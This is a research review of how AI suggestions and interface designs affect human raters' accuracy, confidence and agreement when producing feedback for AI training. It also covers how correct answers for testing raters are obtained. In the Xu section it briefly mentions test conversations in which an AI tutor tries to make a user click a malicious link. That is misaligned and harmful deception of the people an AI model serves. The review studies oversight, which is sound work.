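Forcing people to think can't help as much when an aid is rarely wrong. Kokje and colleagues had 80 people decide whether pairs of photos showed the same man, with software that was right 92.5 percent of the time. For half the pairs, people saw the software's answer immediately. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it, which they did about 27 percent of the time.

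Overall accuracy was about the same whether or not people had to ask for the software's answer. When the software was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask, with about 13 percent lower odds of a correct decision. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 12 of the 160 pairs came with a wrong answer, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. At this level of software accuracy, a(right) also has about 12 times as much weight in the formula as a(wrong), so even a large improvement in catching errors can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

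Forcing has also failed where mistakes are serious. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition.

Forcing sometimes works, possibly because it gives people time to think of other possibilities. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* proposes that early advice makes one answer dominant, whereas people who judge first can compare the advice with alternatives they already have in mind. It recommends that people also ask what evidence would distinguish the aid's answer from the strongest alternative.

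People also need a practical way to check the advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to one sentence in a source can make the advice that easy to check, but several paragraphs of reasoning may not.

### A chart that helped without seeming helpful

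Some displays improve people's judgments without impressing them. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words in Amazon reviews that are misleading on their own. For example, "problems" is a sign of a positive review because customers often write "no more problems." They had 300 people judge four such words each, using one of six interfaces. People without any tools were right half the time, no better than guessing.

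A pie chart showing how many positive and negative reviews contained a given word made people significantly more accurate. But they did not find the interface significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without any tools did. A developer who kept only the tools people called helpful might have discarded the chart.

People may have had good reason to rate the chart poorly. It made the answer almost obvious, but people who saw only the chart had trouble listing situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. They may have rated how well the chart helped them understand the word, while the accuracy score measured only whether they chose the right side.

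The interfaces that combined the chart with sample reviews or common phrases improved accuracy, and people found them more understandable, helpful and trustworthy. None of the tools significantly changed people's confidence or workload. So people can like a tool that also helps them judge accurately, and adding the reason for an answer may be a way to achieve both.

### Prompts that seemed helpful

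People can also appreciate a step that doesn't clearly help them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced thinking on longer texts, which are closer to what many raters judge. They had 214 people review an AI model's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, people answered a question about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a key step changed or failed, both, or neither.

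People who answered both sets of questions rated them significantly more helpful than people who answered only one set, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower than any other group's. Over-reliance was lowest among people who considered only the plan's assumptions and highest among those who considered only what might change, and only these two groups differed significantly. Neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the questions reduced over-reliance.

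The results for overall accuracy are harder to interpret. In the raw data, people who considered the assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, this group had the lowest accuracy, at 33 percent compared with 52 percent for people who answered no questions. Tasks that contained errors also went from being harder than the others to being easier. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case its results would support the assumptions question.

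People also found answering both sets of questions more mentally demanding than answering only the set about assumptions. They don't always prefer the easiest design, and a demanding prompt may seem helpful partly because it takes effort.

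## What AI suggestions do to raters' confidence, labels and accuracy

Developers increasingly have a language model suggest a label, which a rater then accepts or changes. The suggestions can make raters more confident and move their labels closer to the model's, but neither change shows that the labels are right. In experiments that scored raters against correct answers, suggestions helped mainly where the model was right. In one experiment, raters did best when they saw the model's evidence without its suggested label.

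### Suggested labels for open-ended questions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, registered their hypotheses in advance and asked online workers to label excerpts from recorded conversations. The 200 main excerpts came from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five workers labeled each excerpt, ticking any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines.

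Some people worked without help, while others saw labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had picked. The labels appeared as plain text, as text with a note that AI had picked them, or as highlights already on the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with Meta's Llama 3.1 and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

The right label is often debatable. In one excerpt, a speaker praises a place for its children's activities and adds, "You come, you get jobs." The suggested label was "Employers," meaning that an employer influenced a health decision. A rater could defend that choice, although the speaker doesn't mention any health decision.

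People felt better about their work when they had suggestions. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their answers, their understanding of the task, their understanding of the community's concerns, and their ability to explain those concerns. On the New York excerpts, all four ratings were significantly higher in every group with suggestions, by small to medium amounts. Most of the ratings were also higher on the Boston excerpts, but the paper is inconsistent about whether confidence was.

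The suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without help, and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels. They probably spent some of the extra time answering an added question about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. They rated the suggestions an average of 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The suggestions changed raters' labels much more than the time they took. Without suggestions, 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had picked were also chosen by a majority of raters. With suggestions on the screen, that share was 81 to 87 percent, depending on the format. The share chosen by all five raters rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the interface highlighted the labels in advance. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

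Such a shift can change what a researcher concludes from the data. Unaided raters applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the least common of three personal motivations for health decisions. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19, making it tied for second most common.

Schroeder and colleagues report 350 participants in the conference proceedings abstract and 410 in the other published version of the study. The figure of 350 matches the design exactly, because seven groups each needed five labels for 200 excerpts, which makes 7,000 annotations, or 20 per person. According to the version with 410, some people completed fewer than 20 excerpts after tasks were reassigned, so the extra 60 were probably people who did only part of the work and their replacements. The difference doesn't affect the main results.

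The study shows that suggestions influenced raters, but it doesn't show that they made raters less accurate, because the experiment had no correct answers to compare the labels with. Unaided raters agreed with one another only to a low or medium degree, so their labels aren't a reliable standard, and GPT-4's labels may sometimes have been more accurate. Each person also answered two test questions on which earlier raters had nearly all agreed. The failure rate was 11.6 percent overall and didn't change significantly with suggestions. That suggests people still understood the basic task, but questions this easy can't show whether they handled the debatable excerpts better or worse.

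### How suggested labels inflate a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues also used the majority labels as an answer key to score the models. Their measure, F1, combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model also gave. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored .47 against the labels of unaided raters and .79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the key changed.

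A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the AI is right with probability m, and that a rater working alone is right with probability h. With a suggestion on the screen, the rater copies it with probability s and otherwise judges independently. Then

share of labels that are correct = s·m + (1 − s)·h

share of labels that match the AI = s + (1 − s)·[m·h + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

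If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, raters are right 80 percent of the time, and they copy 60 percent of the suggestions, the results are:

| | Raters work alone | Raters see suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 74% |
| Labels that match the AI | 62% | 85% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 77% |

The labels have become less accurate, but the AI appears to have improved by 23 points. Raters also agree more often because they are copying from the same source. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the worse labels.

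Copying the AI can also make labels more accurate. If the AI in this example were right 90 percent of the time, the share of correct labels would rise from 80 to 86 percent. But most of the agreement between the labels and the AI would still come from copying, so that agreement would be poor evidence of how good the AI was.

The same labels could favor other models too. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, it got .62, well above what either model scored against unaided raters. The two models seem to apply the labels similarly. A developer who compares several models on labels that GPT-4 suggested may therefore favor those that resemble GPT-4.

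### Verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested AI suggestions with online raters, who judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and the researchers used their majority verdict as the correct answer.

The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

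The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1 percent, so raters who copied its verdicts would have become more accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the raters' votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences, which probably overstates the combined accuracy a little.

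Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 72 people. For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the full display would include a quotation about how much vitamin C adults need (40 mg a day) and another about how much strawberries contain (58.8 mg per 100 grams). Below these would be the AI's reasoning, its verdict of "Accurate" and its confidence of 95 percent. Raters who see the verdict can skip comparing the two numbers, which they would have to do with the quotations alone.

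The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 percent is not in the paper but follows from the other two figures in its row.) The reasoning and verdict improved accuracy most when the AI was right but seriously reduced it when the AI was wrong. Quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and they were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall.

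That overall gain is less certain than the damage from the fuller display. The gain's p-value was .023, which is modest support for a result from one of nine comparisons. The drop on sentences the AI got wrong had a p-value below .001, and it also appeared when the display included the AI's confidence.

People shown only the AI's verdict were somewhat less accurate when it was wrong, but the drop was too small to be statistically significant evidence of over-reliance. Adding a confidence score made the drop just significant. People still followed wrong verdicts too often, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and were all low on these sentences, which should in principle have helped people decide when to doubt the AI.

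Two other displays had little effect, so they didn't cause over-reliance. One showed only search results, and the other showed a debate between AI arguments that the sentence was accurate and AI arguments that it wasn't. Raters who saw the debate were 64.9 percent accurate, slightly but not significantly below people without help. Raters may have ignored these displays, and the debate was twice as long as any other display.

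It isn't surprising that quotations worked best on this set of sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time. Given the accuracies in the table, the fuller display would do better than quotations only if the AI were right more than about 74 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help outperformed quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

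Neither warnings nor a bonus stopped raters from relying too much on the AI. Raters saw warnings in several places in the interface that the information could be misleading. In a further experiment, raters who got at least 80 percent of their judgments right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did much worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong. This suggests that raters weren't simply being careless, though a larger bonus might have had more effect.

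Every form of help also made people slower. Search results alone took the most time but didn't improve accuracy, so a developer who used time to measure how carefully raters worked would have picked the wrong display.

### How practice changed the benefit

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of experiments with raters recruited from the same pool, many of whom had by then done more fact-checking. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters were now right 74.1 percent of the time, up from 67.3 percent in the second wave. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent, a statistically significant drop.

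One explanation is that practiced raters could find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. But the study didn't follow the same people across waves, so the comparison can't show how much any one person learned. Weaker raters may have dropped out, and some people may have recognized sentences from earlier waves. Whatever the cause, how much an aid helped new raters didn't predict how much it helped a more skilled group.

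Much of the gain in the paper's best result may also have come from practice rather than from the quotations, as the researchers acknowledge. After the second wave, they collected more judgments from raters who had the quotations. Majority votes from these raters, combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, were right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.3 percent when the AI was combined with unaided raters. But the unaided votes came from the first wave, before many of the raters had practiced. In the third wave, when both groups worked at the same stage, the combination was right 90.5 percent of the time with quotations and 90.3 percent with unaided raters.

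Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess," which Jain and colleagues counted as an error. Help that only persuaded unsure raters to pick an answer could therefore raise measured accuracy, because guesses are sometimes right. This scoring is defensible because developers often need a label for every item, but it hides whether an aid makes raters less willing to admit doubt.

### Two likely answers to hard questions

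Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar effects on a more varied set of 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, long stories, web research and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Jain directed this project too, so it isn't a fully independent check. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

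The researchers selected the questions on which the AI was least confident. For each question, the AI gave its two most likely answers with short explanations, and 46 people saw both before giving their own answer. The table compares these people with people who had no suggestions, on the 122 questions set aside for testing.

| Questions | No suggestions | Two suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's own answer was right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
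| AI's own answer was wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

People who saw the AI's suggestions slightly outperformed the AI, which answered 37.7 percent of questions correctly. Their 17-point gain on questions the AI got right was statistically significant, but their 5-point gain on the other questions was not, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13.

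Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. When the AI's first suggestion was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61 percent of the time. They were right in 22.0 percent of those cases, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, and in 28.9 percent of the cases where they rejected both. But people chose whether to reject the suggestions, so those who did may have known more or had easier questions.

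Unlike the AI's verdicts and reasoning in the fact-checking experiment, the suggestions also didn't make people less accurate than they would have been alone. Unaided people were right on only about one in five of the questions the AI got wrong, so they had little accuracy to lose. It is safer to say that the suggestions failed to help than that they misled people, at least on average.

The overall gain is much smaller when a developer collects several labels per question and takes the majority vote. Accuracy then rose only from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, probably because the suggestions led different people to the same mistakes.

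The averages also hide large differences between types of question. Xu and colleagues searched all 191 low-confidence questions, including those they had used to set up the method, for cases in which suggestions seemed to have changed the majority's answer. In 24 cases, one of the suggestions was right and the majority moved to it. In 15, both suggestions were wrong and the majority abandoned the correct answer that unaided people had given.

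Questions about long stories accounted for ten of the 24 improvements and one of the 15 losses. Questions that required web research accounted for one improvement and eight losses. With a long story, a reader who has a suggested answer knows what to look for and can check it against the text. With web research, people may stop searching once they have a plausible answer. Each majority came from only a few people, so some of these changes were probably due to chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is large.

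People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right. The order of suggestions, like their content, can therefore influence labels.

In another version of the task, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered most of them, asked people to help with those it was unsure about, and combined the answers into a final one. This helped with some web research, but it got none of the 17 test questions about deception right, while a majority of unaided people got nine right. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson. No one was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered every question they were shown correctly without affecting the result.

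These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes, so accepting their suggestions will reduce accuracy less on average. But developers tend to need human raters most on items where a model is unreliable, and a rater's agreement with the model is least informative on those items.

### Why agreement can feel like confirmation

When a rater and an AI reach the same answer independently, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 70 percent of the time and raters are right 80 percent of the time, an answer that both reach independently is correct 90 percent of the time. If raters copy 60 percent of the suggestions, a matching answer is correct only 76 percent of the time. Copying also raises the share of items with matching answers from 62 to 85 percent. Raters who take each match as confirmation will therefore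 feel confirmed more often, even though each match is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Koriat's account of confidence suggests why raters might not notice the difference. If people feel sure when the clues that come to mind support the same answer, a suggestion adds a clue and may prompt them to think of others that support it. A rater who reads that a speaker was influenced by an employer will probably notice the word "jobs." The answer then seems well supported, although the rater has only found what the suggestion prompted them to look for.

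This would also explain why quotations did less harm than verdicts. Quotations give raters no conclusion to agree with, so they have to compare the evidence with the sentence themselves, which can expose mistakes that agreeing with a verdict can't.

None of these experiments tested the explanation directly, and there are others. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that their raters may have learned the labeling scheme from the suggestions, in which case some of the added confidence was justified. People may also feel more confident simply because someone, or something, shares responsibility for the answer. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare confidence with accuracy on the same items, and the three main studies don't allow that:

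| Study | What raters felt | Whether raters were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Higher confidence and understanding with suggestions | No correct answers, apart from easy test questions |
| Jain and colleagues | Asked about confidence and helpfulness, but reported no results | Measured for every form of help |
| Xu and colleagues | Asked about confidence, but did not compare it between forms of help | Measured for every form of help |

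The confidence result comes from one task and the accuracy results from others, so together they don't show that suggestions make people more confident and less accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* measured both confidence and accuracy, and in that study an explanation raised confidence without raising accuracy.

Raters' existing attitudes toward AI may predict their accuracy better than how they feel about the tool afterwards. In a dissertation on data annotation, Beck asked people to check labels described as AI-generated. Those who were more skeptical of AI judged the labels more accurately, though they may also have differed in ways that matter more, such as experience. People were also less likely to correct a label if they had to supply the right value. An interface that makes accepting a suggestion easier than correcting it can therefore make raters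 appear to agree with labels even when they have noticed a problem.

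## What comparisons of feedback interfaces have found

Few researchers have compared rating tools and recorded both raters' opinions of them and the quality of the resulting feedback. In two of the four studies that measured perceived ease or workload, the tool that raters found easiest also produced the best feedback. Ratings of usefulness were a better guide to feedback quality, but that evidence comes from only 46 people.

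### Scoring one item or choosing between two

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had university students judge machine translations of TED talks from German into English. Sixteen students scored 800 translations one at a time, from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair or stated no preference. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of judgment and used it to improve a translation system.

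| | Five-point scores | Choice between two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.80 | 5.69 |
| Agreement between raters | .23 | .24 |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgments | .40 | .51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | .22 | .13 |
| Improvement in the translation system | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

(Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The improvement is in BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, on which the system started at 27.0.)

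Raters found choosing between pairs slightly easier than giving scores, but models learned more from the scores. Agreement between raters was about the same for both methods, and rose to .28 for the scores once the researchers adjusted for how strict each rater was. The students who chose between pairs seemed more consistent with themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Much of the advantage of scores seems to come from what they record, so these results don't show that people judged better when they gave scores. Someone choosing between two bad translations can't report that both are bad. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on simulated feedback, which they calculated by comparing each translation with a human one, and found a similar gap, with correlations of .26 for scores and .13 for choices.

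When the researchers kept only the eight scorers who were most consistent with themselves, agreement between raters rose to .51, but the translation system did not improve further. This may be partly because the reward model had fewer people's scores to learn from.

The difference in ease is also uncertain, because different students did the two tasks and the researchers reported no significance test. The students' complaints are more informative than the averages. Students who scored translations struggled to weigh different kinds of errors and to score long sentences with a few serious mistakes. Those who compared pairs of translations struggled when the two were similar or equally bad.

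In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people trained simulated robots by judging video clips one or two seconds long. They spent 30 minutes rating single clips using two categories, such as good and bad, and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. They found choosing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, the opposite of what the translation students reported. Rating was probably easier here because participants had two ratings to pick from, instead of the translation students' five, and only one clip to watch at a time.

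In this study, rating clips was easier than choosing between them and worked at least as well. People rated about 14 clips a minute but made only about 9 choices, and robots trained on the ratings performed as well or better in the two tasks with a known goal. Yet people were evenly split on which method they liked more, and one preferred choosing because it was more challenging. So a question about effort can't replace a question about preference, even though both measures are subjective.

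### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a more complicated tool with ten people who had at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning. Participants trained a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools. With the standard tool, they compared two clips and chose the better one. The new tool arranged up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar ones together. Participants picked two groups and judged which was better, and the software turned that answer into several pairwise preferences.

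The researchers knew the true reward for each clip, so they could count mistakes.

| | Pairwise tool | Group tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of use | Rated higher | Rated lower |
| Efficiency and usefulness | Rated lower | Rated higher |
| Preferences recorded in the same time | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

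For every 100 preferences an expert recorded with the pairwise tool, about 87 were right. In the same time, an expert using the group tool would record about 187, of which about 167 would be right.

The difference in the robots' performance is less certain. Kompatscher and colleagues say their sample is too small to claim statistical significance. The group tool produced the better robot in seven of ten cases, but if the tools were equally good, one of them would still win at least seven of ten by chance about a third of the time.

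The experts may have made fewer errors with the group tool because their comparisons were easier, not because they judged more carefully. The tool let them choose some of the comparisons themselves, and two clearly different groups are easier to tell apart than two similar clips. Collecting more preferences also doesn't guarantee a better robot. In the researchers' simulations, group comparisons selected by software did worse than pairs when both methods used the same number of preferences.

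The experts found the pairwise tool easier but the group tool more useful, so a choice based on their opinions would depend on which question they were asked. Even the expert who trained the best robot in the study called the group tool "more cognitively demanding." Shi, who helped develop the group tool, later described it as reducing cognitive load, contrary to what the experts reported.

### Splitting answers into claims

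The best evidence that a feedback interface can make judgments of text more accurate comes from a test of DxHF, a tool that breaks answers into separate claims. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 160 online raters choose the more helpful answer in ten pairs of chatbot answers, five shown with DxHF and five in a plain side-by-side display. The researchers scored these choices against preference labels from an existing public dataset.

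Raters were right 66.3 percent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 percent with the plain display, a statistically significant difference of about 37 correct answers in 800. Excluding raters who reported the highest level of certainty increased the gain to 6.4 points. DxHF also took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison. The extra time may be worthwhile, because a developer using the plain display would need a majority vote of three people to reach 67 percent, assuming their errors were independent.

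Raters' comments were mostly favorable. One wrote that DxHF made comparison "easier and faster," although raters were slower with it on average. Others found the plain display easier and would use DxHF only for complicated questions. One rater warned that people might analyze the claims without reading the text as a whole. Shi and colleagues also asked raters how confident they were in each answer but did not compare confidence between the tools, so only these comments can be compared with accuracy.

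A follow-up study did include ratings. Thirty-six new raters used the full version of DxHF and two reduced versions, judging three pairs of answers with each. One reduced version had no links between similar claims, and the other didn't fade the less relevant claims to gray.

| Version | Average usefulness rating | Accuracy | Correct answers implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 4.31 | 66.7% | 72 of 108 |
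| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% | 71 of 108 |
| Without fading | 3.81 | 63.0% | 68 of 108 |

The three versions ranked in the same order on rated usefulness and accuracy, so opinions and results agree here. But the top two versions differed in accuracy by a single answer, and two unrelated measures would rank three versions identically one time in six. The usefulness ratings differed significantly, but the researchers reported no test for accuracy. The ratings also didn't cover the plain display, so they can't show whether raters found DxHF more useful than an ordinary interface.

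Better feedback doesn't always take longer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for the mistake in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. They found the exact step 85.2 percent of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1 percent with ordinary text, and averaged slightly less time with the graph (57.9 seconds instead of 64.7). In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), raters marked errors in three translations side by side instead of one at a time, which cut the time per item from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and raised agreement.

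### Six ways to ask for an opinion

In the largest of these studies, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026, written in 2022) analyzed data from 360 online participants. Participants helped software shorten news articles or improve the colors in photos, tasks that have no correct answers. In each round they judged one or more versions, and the software used their answers to produce new ones.

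Each participant used one of six formats: a slider for a single version, a choice between two versions, a slider for each of several versions, a strict ranking, a ranking that allowed ties, or a ranking on a labeled scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent." Participants then rated their satisfaction and how clear their feedback had been, from 0 to 100. The table gives estimates from the paper's statistical models, which cover five of the formats.

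| Format | Satisfaction, articles | Satisfaction, photos | Clarity, articles | Clarity, photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice between two | 69 | 58 | 76 | 69 |
| Several sliders | 56 | 61 | 73 | 80 |
| Strict ranking | 58 | 62 | 73 | 77 |
| Ranking with ties | 59 | 64 | 71 | 79 |
| Ranking on a labeled scale | 65 | 60 | 75 | 83 |

The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on some of the averages and on which differences are significant, so small differences deserve little weight. Even so, no interface was consistently the most satisfying. People who chose between two versions were the most satisfied group when the task involved articles, but the least satisfied when it involved photos. With photos, people who used the labeled scale felt their feedback was much clearer than people who chose between two, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

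Ou and colleagues measured effort by time and number of rounds. Judging several versions took longer per round than choosing between two, but did not take longer per version. People who used a single slider needed more rounds than people who chose between two versions or used several sliders.

Differences in the quality of the results were hard to detect. The researchers compared the shortened articles with human-written summaries on four measures of word overlap. Of the 20 comparisons between the labeled scale and the other formats, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. The photos had no comparable standard, because good color is partly a matter of taste.

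The researchers nevertheless recommend the labeled scale. One of their main reasons is that its users gave higher ratings as the rounds went on, and that the software inferred stronger preferences from their rankings. But both measures come from the feedback people gave through the interface, so a format that encourages generous ratings could produce the same pattern without better results.

### Correcting, editing and ranking

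In some interfaces, people correct an answer instead of only judging it. For *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators produce good descriptions of images for 21 prompts, using a different tool for each third of the prompts. With onPanda, the annotator corrects the first wrong word, and the model rewrites everything after it. With POTATO, the annotator edits the whole answer by hand. With Argilla, the annotator ranks four answers, and the top-ranked one is the result. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then compared the finished descriptions in pairs.

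| Tool | Workload (0–10) | Median time per prompt | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| onPanda | 3.1 | 330 seconds | 66.7% |
| Argilla | 5.4 | 336 seconds | 28.6% |
| POTATO | 6.8 | 681 seconds | 54.8% |

The tool with the lowest workload also produced the best descriptions. But the annotators found ranking less taxing than editing by hand, even though it produced much worse descriptions. They may have ranked the answers well, but they could only pick from what the model had already written, and for 10 of the 21 prompts none of the four answers was good enough.

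onPanda's lead over hand editing may also be small. When people rather than GPT-5.5 made the comparison, they preferred the onPanda description to the hand-edited one 54.8 percent of the time. Three annotators are far too few to establish how much work a tool usually takes.

### How often opinions and results agree

| Study | People | Raters' reports favored | Results favored | Same tool? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
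| Kreutzer and colleagues | 30 | Choosing (easier) | Scoring | No |
| White and colleagues | 20 | Single ratings (less demanding); neither (liking) | Single ratings, slightly | Yes for effort |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | 10 | Pairs (easier); groups (more useful) | Groups | No for ease, yes for usefulness |
| Shi and colleagues, follow-up | 36 | Full version (more useful) | Full version, by one answer | Yes |
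| Ou and colleagues | 360 | Different formats for different tasks | No clear winner | Unclear |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | onPanda (lowest workload) | onPanda | Yes for the best tool only |

Ratings of ease or workload identified the better tool in two of four studies, which had 63 participants between them. Usefulness ratings did so in both studies that collected them. This may not be luck, because a rater may notice that a tool provides more information or control even when it is harder to use. But usefulness ratings can also be misleading. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught fewer of the aid's errors with the explanations that most of them found more helpful.

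Only the group-comparison and DxHF studies scored people's judgments against known answers. The others measured agreement, speed or the quality of the final output, which all depend on more than whether raters were right. Most of the researchers were also testing their own tool or method, and they may be more likely to publish when people like it and it works. That would make opinions and results seem to agree more often than they do.

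*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls interface design for preference data "more of an art than a science" because researchers have rarely studied how small changes affect raters. Evidence on whether easier tools are better is also limited. In two of four studies, the tool raters found easier was also the better one. If that rate were exact, knowing which tool raters found easier wouldn't help a developer tell which is better. But with only four studies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

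## Finding correct answers to test raters against

Few studies of feedback interfaces score raters against known answers, partly because those answers are hard to get. Developers can get them from automatic checks, planted errors, experts or later events, but each source misses some kinds of mistake. Agreement among raters is much easier to measure, but it can rise while accuracy falls.

### Tasks a machine can check

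To find out whether raters can tell working code from broken code, a developer can run tests on the code and compare the results with the ratings. An assertive explanation doesn't affect the test results, but a test covers only what its author thought to check.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct code for not following details that the task never mentioned, and others pass incomplete code. If a developer used these tests to score raters, some raters would lose points for judging the code correctly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an earlier audit, in which reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 tasks. OpenAI had picked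 tasks that one of its models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark was probably lower.

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. The maintainers rejected some changes for bugs and others only for poor code quality.

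Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) explains, the check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the original claim. Translating a claim into Lean therefore takes judgment. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Read literally, this is false because the empty set is compact but has no points. A faithful translation must exclude it. In a pilot study for that paper, 19 percent of machine translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way.

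Translation errors can pass Lean's check. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts compared 494 machine-translated statements with the 20 research papers they came from. They found 21 that didn't match, all in files that Lean had accepted. A developer can therefore trust Lean on whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the statement it proves matches the original.

### Planted errors

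A developer can also create a planted-error item by adding a known mistake to an answer. The altered version is then worse than the original, even if nobody has verified the rest of the answer.

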